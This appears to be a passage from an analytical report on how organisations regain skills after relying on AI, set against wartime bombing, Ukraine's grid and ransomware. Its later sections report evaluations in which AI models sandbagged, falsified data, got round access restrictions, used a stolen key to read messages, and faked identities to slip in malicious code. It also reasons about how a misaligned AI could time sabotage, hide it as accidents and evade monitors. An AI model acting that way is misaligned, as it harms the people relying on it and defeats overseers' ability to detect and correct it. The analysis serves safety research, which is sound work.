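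However, some of these times are probably much too long for a hospital that has only switched off an AI. Its wards are not flooded, and its staff still have homes and childcare and are not afraid to come to work. New Orleans needed to rebuild houses and schools before many doctors would consider returning. *The New Orleans Index at Twenty* (Plyer, Gardere and colleagues, 2025) reports that the metropolitan area has 10% fewer jobs and 7% fewer people than in 2000. Those declines reflect the pandemic and the automation of local industries as well as the hurricane, so they do not measure how long people need to relearn skills.

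In New Orleans, demand for hospital beds fell because people had left, which made it easier for a reduced staff to cope. An intact hospital taking work back from an AI would still have all its patients, so staff would have to practise while handling a normal workload.

These errors do not predictably cancel out. Disaster recovery times are probably too long an estimate for a single hospital with undamaged buildings and skilled neighbours, and probably too short for a whole profession that has lost the same skill.

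### Threats that respond without intending anything

The contrast between disasters and opponents is less sharp than it first appears, because some natural threats also tend to arrive when people are weak. Aftershocks are the simplest example. Seismologists describe their frequency with a rule that Fusakichi Omori discovered in 1894 and others later generalised:

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

Here n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day, t is days since the main earthquake, and K and c are constants that vary between earthquakes. The exponent p is usually close to 1. If it is exactly 1 and c is small, about as many aftershocks come between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100. Aftershocks therefore cluster when rescue workers are exhausted and buildings are cracked. In New Zealand, a large earthquake in September 2010 killed nobody directly, but a smaller one the following February, much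 closer to the centre of Christchurch, killed 185 people.

Aftershocks follow the main earthquake, so a planner who assumed that earthquakes arrive at random would underestimate the danger of another one during recovery. But their timing doesn't depend on how far people have recovered. If Christchurch had repaired every building by Christmas 2010, the February 2011 earthquake would still have happened, though it would have done less harm.

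The timing of epidemics does depend on the state of the population. Suppose each person with a disease would infect five others if nobody were immune. The disease can spread only while more than a fifth of the population is susceptible, because otherwise each case leads to less than one new case on average. If an outbreak leaves 10% susceptible, and births and fading immunity add two percentage points a year, there can be no new epidemic for five years. The population then becomes vulnerable again, and someone who looked only at the dates of the epidemics might mistake the gap for deliberate timing.

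Behaviour can produce a similar pattern, since people take precautions when cases rise and drop them when cases fall, which lets the disease return. An epidemic can also drive away the people needed to fight it. Ochi and colleagues note that routine health care collapsed during the 2014 Ebola outbreak as both patients and staff avoided clinics for fear of infection.

A threat can hit people when they are weak without any intention to do so, and this might be true of a misaligned AI too. If an AI system made more errors whenever fewer people checked its work, the damage would peak during skill shortages even if nothing had planned it. Planners could estimate from past cases how the risk changes with people's readiness, much as epidemiologists do for a virus.

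A strategic adversary makes that estimate unreliable because it can use information that does not physically affect it. The number of immune people affects a virus, but a retraining timetable does not. An AI that could read the timetable might learn that the night staff will be the last to practise with the most dangerous drugs. It could then choose those drugs and a month before the night staff have practised with them.

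An opponent can also pass up an opportunity. A virus spreads as soon as enough people are susceptible and somebody brings it in. In the example, an outbreak would start once 20% were susceptible, even though one at 60% would be far larger. An opponent can hold back at 20% in the hope that the share will reach 60%.

The remaining difference between natural disasters and an opponent's attacks is when they recur. Hsiang and Jina find that the losses from successive cyclones add up because countries have not recovered from one before the next arrives. Hurricanes Zeta, Ida and Francine have all hit metropolitan New Orleans since 2020, but they came during the hurricane season, so the city could use the winters for repairs. An opponent that wanted to prevent recovery would have no reason to leave such gaps, and human enemies have often attacked during repairs.

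A misaligned AI can misjudge how prepared people are, which gives defenders an advantage they don't have against a natural disaster. An AI that overestimated how much its users had relearned might decide not to act, and one that couldn't tell might have to wait. An organisation therefore has a reason to keep its retraining records on systems the AI cannot read. Hiding these records would not help against a virus or a flood, because neither is affected by how prepared people appear to be.

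## Recovery under repeated attack

The Allied bombing of Germany's synthetic fuel plants in 1944 and 1945 is the best-recorded case of an enemy that struck, watched the repairs and struck again. The plants made fuel from coal and supplied all of Germany's aviation gasoline. American investigators examined the plants and their records after the war, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) gives the main results.

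### The Leuna works

Leuna was the largest of the plants, with about 33,000 workers. A raid on 12 May 1944 stopped production, and several thousand men had part of the plant running again about ten days later. Bombers returned on 28 May. Production resumed on 3 June and reached 75% of capacity by early July. A raid on 7 July stopped production for two days, and another on 20 July stopped it for three. The plant was back at 35% when bombers hit it on 28 and 29 July, and those raids and five more kept it closed until 14 October. Output then rose to 28% by 20 November, just before six heavy raids in three weeks.

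*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), a text based on inspections by the Survey's Oil Division, logs the damage from each raid and estimates how long the repairs would take. These are ten of its entries, with output as a share of normal production:

| Raid | Tons of bombs that hit the plant | Output just before | Output a week later | Estimated time to reach 70% |
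|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | 95 | 96% | 0 | no estimate |
| 28 May | 41 | 8% | 0 | 22 days |
| 7 July | 31 | 76% | 31% | under 14 days |
| 20 July | 87 | 53% | 35% | 14 days |
| 28–29 July | 291 | 35% | 0 | 120–150 days |
| 24 August | 75 | 0 | 0 | 180 days |
| 7 October | 1 | 0 | 0 | over 90 days |
| 21 November | 54 | 28% | 0 | no estimate |
| 14 January 1945 | 260 | 15% | 0 | 270 days |
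| 4–5 April | 61 | 20% | 0 | about 10 months |

At first, Leuna's workers got faster at repairs. The raids of 12 May and 20 July each hit the plant with roughly 90 tons of bombs and caused at least 250 major breaks in its pipes and cables. The plant took ten days to restart after the May raid but only three after the July one, presumably because its crews had practised on the same kinds of damage.

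The raid of 20 July hit the Leuna plant while it was working and seemed likely to set it back about two weeks. Damage began to accumulate after the much heavier raids of 28 and 29 July, when it was estimated that the plant could be back at 80% by late December. Fewer bombs hit the plant on 24 August than on 20 July, but afterwards it was not expected to reach even 70% until late February, at least eight weeks later than the previous estimate for 80%.

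This is the reverse of the earlier worked illustration, where strikes take away a share of whatever people have regained and so add the least delay when people have recovered the least. At Leuna, the raids also added to a queue of unfinished repairs. Which pattern applies to relearning depends on what an opponent attacks. Driving away half of the newly trained staff would follow the first pattern, and corrupting another set of records before anyone had checked the last set would follow the second. The comparison between the two raids is rough, though, because the August bombs also hit the waterworks and the gas plant, which were hard to replace.

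Histories usually say that Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity. The figure comes from the Survey, which applies it to the whole period from the first raid to the end of the war. The log supports it, since linear interpolation between the log's figures gives an average of roughly 10% from 12 May 1944 to the last raid in April 1945. More than 40% of that output came from the 40 days between the second and third raids, when the Allies were using most of their bombers to support the invasion of Normandy. The Survey and the log agree that the first raid stopped production, but *Defeat*, a chapter of the historian Williamson Murray's book *Strategy for Defeat*, puts the loss from that raid at only 18% of Leuna's capacity. Murray's figure may refer to lasting damage.

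The attackers knew quite a lot about the repairs, according to Murray. Decoded German messages showed American commanders that the fuel shortage was general, which persuaded them to continue the attacks. For airfields in France, the messages also showed when the Germans had finished repairs or abandoned a base. Workers rebuilding the fuel plants had a saying that ended "tomorrow the bombers will come again." After the June raids, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that restoring fuel production would take six to eight weeks and that, without better protection, the enemy would notice the recovery and destroy it.

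Even so, an opponent that can watch a recovery is not necessarily free to exploit it. The Allies had excellent information about Leuna and strong reasons to return, but their bombers did not always come at the worst moment for the plant, because cloud, smoke screens and the needs of the armies in France also decided when they flew. The 40-day gap let the plant get back to three-quarters of capacity.

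The raids killed about 1% of the workers at the Leuna plant. The rest did not have to relearn anything, and nobody doubted that they could run the plant. *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* attributes most of the lost production to "the destruction of man-hours rather than equipment". Crews spent their time mending water mains instead of making fuel. An opponent could prevent retraining in much the same way, by creating enough small emergencies that experienced staff have no time to teach.

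### What a pause did for Schweinfurt

The bombers could not return so soon to the ball-bearing plants around Schweinfurt, in southern Germany, which made about half of the country's bearings. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers severely damaged the plants, and production in September was 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 36 of the bombers. They returned with 228 on 14 October and lost 62.

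A force that loses 27% of its aircraft in every raid shrinks to about half its size after two. American commanders responded by suspending attacks on targets beyond the range of their fighter escorts, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday*. Schweinfurt had four months without a raid. According to the Survey, the German government appointed an official who could requisition whatever men and materials the bearing industry needed. Firms spread production over more sites, drew on large stocks, and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. Raids resumed in 1944, but bearing production was back to its original level by that autumn. The Survey found no evidence that the campaign had measurably affected essential war production.

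The pause probably helped, but it is not the only difference between Schweinfurt and Leuna. The bombs at Schweinfurt damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside them, and a firm can move machines. A synthetic fuel plant is a large network of connected parts that is hard to split up. Germany also had no large stocks of fuel to draw on.

The synthetic rubber plant at Hüls, which American bombers attacked as a primary target in June 1943, gives a cleaner baseline for recovery time. It closed for a month, was back to 72% of full production after three months and reached full production after seven. A planner would find similar recovery times in records of accidents. Leuna never had close to seven months between attacks in which to recover.

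Raids had become less dangerous for the bombers by the time they attacked Leuna. Long-range fighters began to escort them in early 1944, and by that spring the German air force could no longer defend effectively. Axelrod and Iliev use "stealth" to mean only whether an attack can be repeated, so by their definition escorted bombing had much more stealth than unescorted bombing, although neither was secret. Defenders can therefore gain time to recover by inflicting heavy losses on the attacker in each strike, even if they can't hide from the next one.

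### Fewer hours for German pilots

German aircraft factories recovered faster than the bearing plants. American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on the aircraft factories in the last week of February 1944, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than in January. Fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September, but by then Germany was running out of pilots.

Murray describes the cycle in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book. When the German air force lost pilots, it cut short the training of their replacements. The replacements were less skilled and died sooner, so the schools had to hurry the next group even more. Until late summer 1942, new German pilots had at least as many training hours as British ones. By the second half of 1943, they had barely half as many. In the types of aircraft they would fly in combat, new German pilots had a third as many hours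 as British pilots and a fifth as many as American pilots.

By July 1944, new German pilots were reaching the front with about 120 flying hours, while American pilots were getting 400, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. A similar site, WW2 Weapons, puts a German fighter pilot's training in 1944 at 112 hours: 2 in gliders, 50 in elementary aircraft, 40 at fighter school and 20 with a replacement group. Both sites are weaker sources than Murray. For German training in combat aircraft, Weapons and Warfare gives 15 to 20 hours, while Murray gives 60 to 80, compared with an average of 225 for British and American pilots.

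Much of this decline came before the attack on fuel, but the raids on Leuna made it much harder to reverse. Germany's synthetic plants made 175,000 tons of aviation gasoline in April 1944, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. The Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production* reports that the shortage forced several cuts in pilot training, and by midsummer flying schools were closing for lack of fuel. According to a Canisius University blog, the German ace Johannes Steinhoff later recalled that hardly any fuel was available for training and that by late 1944 the average young pilot flew only two missions before being killed.

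The schools also lost teachers. At a meeting in mid-May 1944, Adolf Galland, who commanded the fighter arm, reported that Germany had lost 489 fighter pilots while its training centres had sent only 396 new ones. To help replace the lost pilots, flying schools had released more than 80 instructors.

That decision is easy to understand, but it would have made the following months worse. If each instructor trained one pilot a month, moving 80 instructors to the front would nearly close the first month's gap of 93 pilots. The next month, the schools would produce only 316 pilots, and the same losses would leave a gap of 173. An organisation relearning its work will face the same temptation to take teachers away from training, because the few people who can still do a job by hand are also the only ones who can teach it.

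Of the cases here, the German air force comes closest to showing how an opponent can prolong the time people need to relearn skills. Allied pilots shot down experienced fliers, attacked training flights, and destroyed the fuel that trainees needed. With fewer good pilots, the Germans were less able to protect their fuel plants, which left even less fuel for training replacements. Anyone who judged the air force's recovery by aircraft production would have thought it was going very well.

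The comparison is limited because German trainees were learning to fly for the first time and had no earlier practice to speed their learning. Their courses also shrank because of the war in Russia and a decision to keep attacking in 1942, when the air force could have rested and rebuilt. Murray argues that many of those losses were avoidable. Germany had therefore caused much of the damage to its training system before the Allies attacked its fuel supply.

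### Ukraine's power grid

*The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity, heating and gas systems every autumn since October 2022, timing each campaign for falling temperatures. On the night of 13 October 2026, missiles and drones seriously damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

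An attacker that knows roughly how long repairs take can choose a date that leaves too little time for them. If a substation takes four months to rebuild and demand peaks in mid-January, a substation destroyed after mid-September will still be out of service at the peak. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported on 1 September that Ukraine's plans for protecting essential services over the winter were only 47% complete. Russia may not have timed its October strike around those plans, since cold weather alone would explain the choice of season.

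Strikes on repairs are better evidence that an enemy is responding to recovery. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reported in November that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. In early December, Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Russia was striking the crews, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Fix it, get hit again*. Like instructors in the German air force, repair crews are slow to replace, and every later recovery depends on them.

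It is hard to say how much of its power supply Ukraine has lost and restored. The International Energy Agency, in *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024), estimated that the country had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity, partly because Russia had occupied some of the plants. Mukhina's *Now on the 1,657th day* (2026) reports that crews from the power company DTEK restored electricity to more than 900,000 homes in one week in September 2026. That figure counts reconnections, which can include the same home several times, and doesn't measure how much generating capacity has been rebuilt. The outlook for generating capacity was much worse. DTEK's chief executive, Maxim Timchenko, expected many of the power stations hit by Russia to stay offline until at least the following summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power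 Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026).

Nearly all of these figures come from Ukrainian officials and companies, who have reasons to publicise the damage and also to keep Russia from learning exactly what they have repaired. Anyone who later collects recovery times from this war will have to account for both motives. Similarly, if an organisation hid its retraining records from an AI, a possibility raised in the previous section, its published recovery time would be of little use to other organisations.

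The grid has kept working partly because Ukraine connected it to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, so that neighbouring countries could supply power. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, also rations electricity through scheduled blackouts, which reduce demand before a shortage can bring down the whole system. After the October strike, its chief executive advised households and businesses to get their own sources of power. Small generators are less efficient than a large power station, but destroying them takes many more missiles. As Timchenko pointed out, none of this protects customers if the lines and substations connecting them to a working power station are destroyed.

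By 4 December 2026, Ukrenergo had extended round-the-clock outages to most of the country. The grid had neither collapsed nor recovered after more than four years. Such a system has no recovery time to measure, so a planner facing repeated attacks would do better to estimate the average level of service people can expect, which was 9% for Leuna, and how far it will drop on the worst days.

### Ransomware on holidays and PHP's emergency fixes

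Criminals who use ransomware lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. In August 2021, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* that they had seen an increase in serious attacks at times when offices are normally closed. Their examples included attacks that year on a fuel pipeline company just before Mother's Day, on a meat producer over Memorial Day weekend, and on a software firm over the Fourth of July.

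These examples fit the idea of an attacker who waits until few people are at work, but a handful of memorable cases could mislead, and the best-known statistic is only weak evidence. The security company FireEye, in *They Come in the Night* (2020), found that 76% of the ransomware attacks it had examined began at weekends, or before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m. on weekdays. Those hours make up 70% of the week, so attacks at random times would fall within them almost as often. Weekends had 27% of the attacks and make up 29% of the week, so there is no sign in this sample that attackers preferred them. Weekday nights had 49% of the attacks and make up 42% of the week, which suggests a mild preference. Even that could be because some attackers were working their own daytime hours, since night in the United States is the working day in Russia and eastern Europe.

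In three-quarters of the incidents in FireEye's data, at least three days passed between the first sign of the intruders and the moment they locked the files. Most of these attackers could therefore choose when to act, whether or not they chose well. The delay also gave defenders some time to find them.

Organisations are sometimes attacked again while they are still recovering. In a September 2023 notice on victims hit by two or more kinds of ransomware, the FBI described pairs of attacks on the same victim within ten days, most of them within 48 hours. It warned that a second attack on an already compromised system could do significant harm. The FBI did not report what share of victims this happens to, and a second attack within two days may well use the same point of entry as the first without anyone having planned to interrupt the repairs. Security firms publish high rates of repeat attack,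 usually from surveys of their potential customers, but those surveys tend to count attacks months apart and so provide little evidence about recovery.

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can lead to new attacks, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Every computer without the fix is then exposed to people who hadn't known about the flaw. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with similar models would exploit them before websites were fixed.

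The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). They accepted this smaller loss to protect their systems from attack while the systems were still vulnerable. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

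Five days is not long, and some intruders may have got in quietly. Still, the case counts against assuming that an opponent will always exploit a known weakness at scale. The race also resembled the one in Axelrod and Iliev's model, because a spreading fix lowers persistence and so favours early attacks. Defenders who can install a fix within hours, or close the site until then, leave very little to exploit. People need longer than that to relearn a skill, but a hospital can similarly leave less to exploit by closing some of its beds while its staff retrain.

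### When attacks speed up recovery

Repeated attacks took a lot of resources in all the military cases. Keeping the Leuna plant down took 6,552 bomber flights, 18,328 tons of bombs and almost a year, and only about a tenth of the bombs fell inside the plant. Smoke screens hid it, and decoy plants nearby drew off many bombs. The Oil Division text counts 500 to 600 anti-aircraft guns around it, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell* gives at least 1,700. Computer criminals need far fewer resources for a second attack, and their main concern is the risk that someone will find and close their way in. The need for stealth imposes the same constraint in the earlier calculation of repeated strikes.

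Attacks can also make the target stronger. The clearest example is German aircraft production, which rose after the raids of February 1944. The government moved responsibility for it from the air force to Speer's ministry, which reorganised badly run firms and reduced the number of aircraft types. Many of these reforms would have been worthwhile in peacetime, but the government adopted them only because of the raids. China's rare earths embargo had a similar effect on the importing countries.

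Recovery seems to depend on how much slack the target has. The Survey attributes the resilience of German industry largely to Germany not having fully mobilised. Many factories ran only one shift, many machines stood idle, and there was enough spare labour to repair bomb damage. At one point, 350,000 people were repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the fuel plants. The pilot schools had no comparable reserve of instructors or fuel and could not get more, so in a crisis they used up what remained.

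Recovery also depends on the time between attacks. The aircraft factories had a chance to reorganise because the Allies moved on to other targets in the spring of 1944. Leuna's repair crews got faster over the first four raids, then fell behind for good when the raids became heavier and came before repairs were finished. Relentless attack can also persuade people that repairs are pointless. By June 1944, after three months of raids on railways in France and Belgium, German railway officials were seriously considering whether to stop repairs, according to a German report that Murray quotes.

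An attack on an organisation that is taking its work back from AI could help or hinder retraining. It could settle any argument about whether retraining was worth the money if the organisation had kept some experienced people in reserve, but if the last few experts had been let go, it could pull the remaining teachers into emergency work. An AI that wanted to keep people dependent would have to consider that an attack might strengthen the case for retraining, and it might do better by causing delays too small to alarm anyone.

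### How far an AI would resemble these enemies

The Allied air forces and the Russian military both acted as strategic adversaries, and they sometimes targeted repairs. Their attacks show that an opponent can make recovery far slower than it would be after a single disaster. However, we can't infer from them how likely a misaligned AI is to behave this way, and the comparison fails in several respects.

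The German government could appoint officials with emergency powers and put hundreds of thousands of people to work because everyone knew who was bombing the country. A misaligned AI's attacks might pass for ordinary faults, such as a corrupted training file or a badly planned rota. People would then have less reason to mobilise, and might blame slow progress on the retraining itself. But an AI that has to make its attacks look like accidents can't do much at once, because people would recognise damage on the scale of 700 broken pipes as deliberate.

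An AI could also be better informed than the Allied commanders, who depended on codebreakers and aerial photographs and still misjudged many targets. If it handled an organisation's email and schedules, it could easily follow the retraining day by day. But the Allies could send bombers to act on what they learned, while an AI may be able to act only through the systems it can still access. If people have removed it from everything except purchasing, it may know exactly which nurses are out of practice but be able to do little more than order the wrong syringes.

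An AI would also have no crews to lose, and it may need almost no resources to repeat a software attack. The Americans stopped bombing Schweinfurt for four months because their losses were too heavy, and a misaligned AI might never face that kind of pressure to pause. But if people can switch it off, it could lose everything the first time someone recognises what it is doing, a risk no air force faced from a single badly disguised raid.

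The military cases also mostly concern damaged equipment. Ukraine's engineers know how to run a substation, and a new transformer lets them do so at once. People who have lost a skill still have to practise after their equipment, records and teachers are back in place. Only the German pilots were short of skill, and they faced an enemy that had far more aircraft and controlled the sky. An AI could similarly disrupt an organisation relearning its work, but one strong enough to do so would probably have easier ways to get what it wanted.

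## What tests of AI systems show about strategic timing

To exploit a relearning window on purpose, an AI would have to keep an unintended goal for months, recognise its own situation, judge when people are weak and wait until then to act. It would also have to carry out a long plan in the physical world or through others. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators often tested whether AI systems misbehave without being asked to and whether they notice they are being tested. They did much less testing of whether systems can judge human weakness or wait. None of the tests described here measured whether an AI waits for human competence to fall, though such a test may exist.

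Most of the evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers build a situation and see what a model does. An incident in ordinary use is stronger evidence about everyday behaviour because nobody arranged it. Neither is enough to show that a model has a lasting hostile aim. Researchers would need to find the same unwanted goal across unrelated tasks, including ones where pursuing it helped no user. No developer or evaluator discussed below reports finding this.

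### Keeping a goal over time

In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 deliberately doing badly in a test to avoid losing capabilities it could use for a long-term goal. This behavior is close to patience, but Apollo also found that goals in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) significantly influenced GPT-5's deception. The result may show how firmly GPT-5 pursues a goal that someone gives it, rather than that it has goals of its own.

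Other developers' models behaved similarly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that two OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 withheld or distorted information that mattered to their tasks. Those models are now more than a year old.

Newer tests look for misbehaviour that nobody asked for, in situations that make it tempting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo ran the last test in this table and OpenAI ran the others:

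| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked off-limits servers during very hard hacking challenges | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

Attacking the servers and getting round restrictions were shortcuts to finishing a task. The false labels, which are harder to explain, appeared in simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra produced none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. This suggests that the falsification depended on what seemed to be at stake rather than on a fixed aim to deceive.

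Serious misbehaviour is rare in everyday work. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and caught it working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception.

OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra used a secret key from a running service to read Slack messages without permission. The monitor classified none of the 34 as part of a broader misaligned plan. If it would have detected such a plan, the true rate of such plans in tasks like these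 is probably below about 1 in 18,000.

The monitor might not recognise a slow plan, though. Each simulation covered only the model's final turn in a conversation, while a relearning window can last for months. One step in a plan that long could pass for an ordinary mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks. Even if a model remembers nothing between conversations, a goal that came from training could last for months because every copy would have it from the start.

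### Telling a test from reality

Models' written reasoning increasingly mentions that they are in a test. Apollo found this in 41% of Astra's samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 51%. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, which look more like real work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. In the original conversations, it was 0.76%, and these were false alarms because the conversations were real.

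To measure test awareness in Claude models, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states, and counts a transcript only if the awareness seems to have shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Such awareness could improve or worsen behaviour. In an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test and behaved well, and others where it treated the situation as fake and took an unauthorised action.

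The improvement from Sol to Astra is hard to interpret because Astra misbehaved less but also noticed tests more often. Apollo says the low rates of misbehaviour it measured in Astra are not substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by comparing the models on simulated coding tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. On those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests a real improvement, but the comparison doesn't account for cases where a model noticed a test without saying so.

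Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real settings as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

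In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of one incident, in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if the setting were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

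An AI waiting for an opportunity would need to tell tests from real situations more reliably than this, because if it mistook a staged crisis for a real one, it would expose itself. But the real incidents did not require patience or a hidden plan. A model that wrongly concludes that nothing is real can do harm at any time, including while people are relearning their work.

### Judging weakness and waiting for it

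The closest evidence on how models exploit people's weaknesses involves the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, which anyone can propose changes to. In the worst case from AISI's test, an agent running Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a real project. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

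AISI then built a simulation based on recent cases of this kind and tested Astra in it, asking it only to solve a hacking challenge. OpenAI reports that Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs, it first made legitimate contributions so that the developers would trust it and be more likely to accept its malicious code later.

This trust-building is the closest result here to how a strategic adversary would behave. Astra acted as if it had judged what would make a reviewer less careful, and it put off the harmful step until it had done some groundwork. But the delay lasted for only part of one task, and the weakness was misplaced trust, not lost skill. Clearer instructions also cut Astra's attacks on outside targets from 60 of 499 runs, when the instructions didn't mention internet access, to 2 of 500, when they more explicitly ruled it out.

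Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know whether this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody real is involved, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real developers.

Anthropic has run one test of when a model acts, which measured whether it could act rarely. Asked to take a harmless action about 1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 never took it in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt gave it substantial help. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. The test provides little evidence about waiting, because an AI that waits for a visible event, such as a hospital's announcement that staff will check doses by hand, does not have to choose at random when to act.

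To test whether an AI waits for a good time to act, researchers could simulate several months at a hospital, give the AI a goal that conflicts with the hospital's, and vary how well the staff can work unaided. The AI would be able to see records of the staff's competence in only half of the runs. If it acted on the conflicting goal mainly when staff were weak, and only when it could see the records, that would be evidence of strategic timing. Runs without the conflicting goal would show whether similar behavior arises without being prompted. The researchers would have to distinguish sabotage from help, because a well-behaved system would also do more when staff were struggling.

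### Long plans and acting through others

Models can now do long technical projects when people ask them to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (put it in a form that a computer can check) in 30 hours. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thinks it is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

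These projects had clear goals and willing users. A plan to keep a hospital dependent on an AI would take months, and its success would hinge on how people reacted. It would also have to keep working after staff noticed problems. Designing a device is also different from running the factory that makes it.

An AI would also have to stay in operation after people tried to remove it. METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small, unauthorised "rogue deployment" but could not make it very robust. Developers have since released several stronger models. METR's assessment also left out indirect ways AI might undermine human control, which would seem to include encouraging people to give up skills they would need to manage without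 AI.

An AI could also seek help from other AIs. In 43% of sampled runs on problems like those in an earlier security incident involving OpenAI's models, Sol speculated about other agents and whether it could contact them. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. Anthropic tested for a milder behaviour, favouritism, by asking models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude had written them. A difference that small would matter little to a hospital that used one copy to check another's work, and it is far from evidence that copies would cooperate in a long plan.

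The real incidents show how long it can take people to notice a problem. Anthropic disclosed three of its four cases in July 2026 but did not find the fourth, from January, until August. Staff could lose another seven months of practice during a delay that long. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### Strategy or narrow pursuit of a task

Some people see early signs of strategic behaviour in these results. Models have invented identities, built trust before abusing it and underperformed to protect a later goal. The Casar letter treats Mythos 5's reasoning as especially troubling because the model reached the correct conclusion and then argued itself out of it. On this view, people should worry before they see a complete plan, since several parts of one have already appeared.

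Others can reply that the testers supplied the goals, made it very hard to succeed honestly and put the models in settings that looked artificial. A model that appears to scheme in such a setting may be playing a role the scenario suggests. The real incidents also have a simpler explanation than a hidden aim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

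The evidence fits narrow pursuit of a task better than a lasting hostile aim. Astra's attacks almost stopped when the instructions became clearer, as one would expect if it had been trying too hard to complete an assignment. This is not conclusive, because an AI with a hostile aim might also behave well under clear rules to avoid suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference between recklessness and scheming. It attacked off-limits servers in more than half of OpenAI's hardest challenges, yet Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

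A model that deceives a reviewer while playing a role still shows that it is able to deceive one. An AI could also interfere with relearning without having a goal of its own. If a supplier instructs its hospital system to maximise use of the product, for example, the system might treat staff retraining as an obstacle and keep finding reasons to postpone it, even though the supplier never intended that. The tests described here did not cover this behaviour, but it would require much less of an AI than forming a secret plan years in advance.

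### How developers rate the present risk

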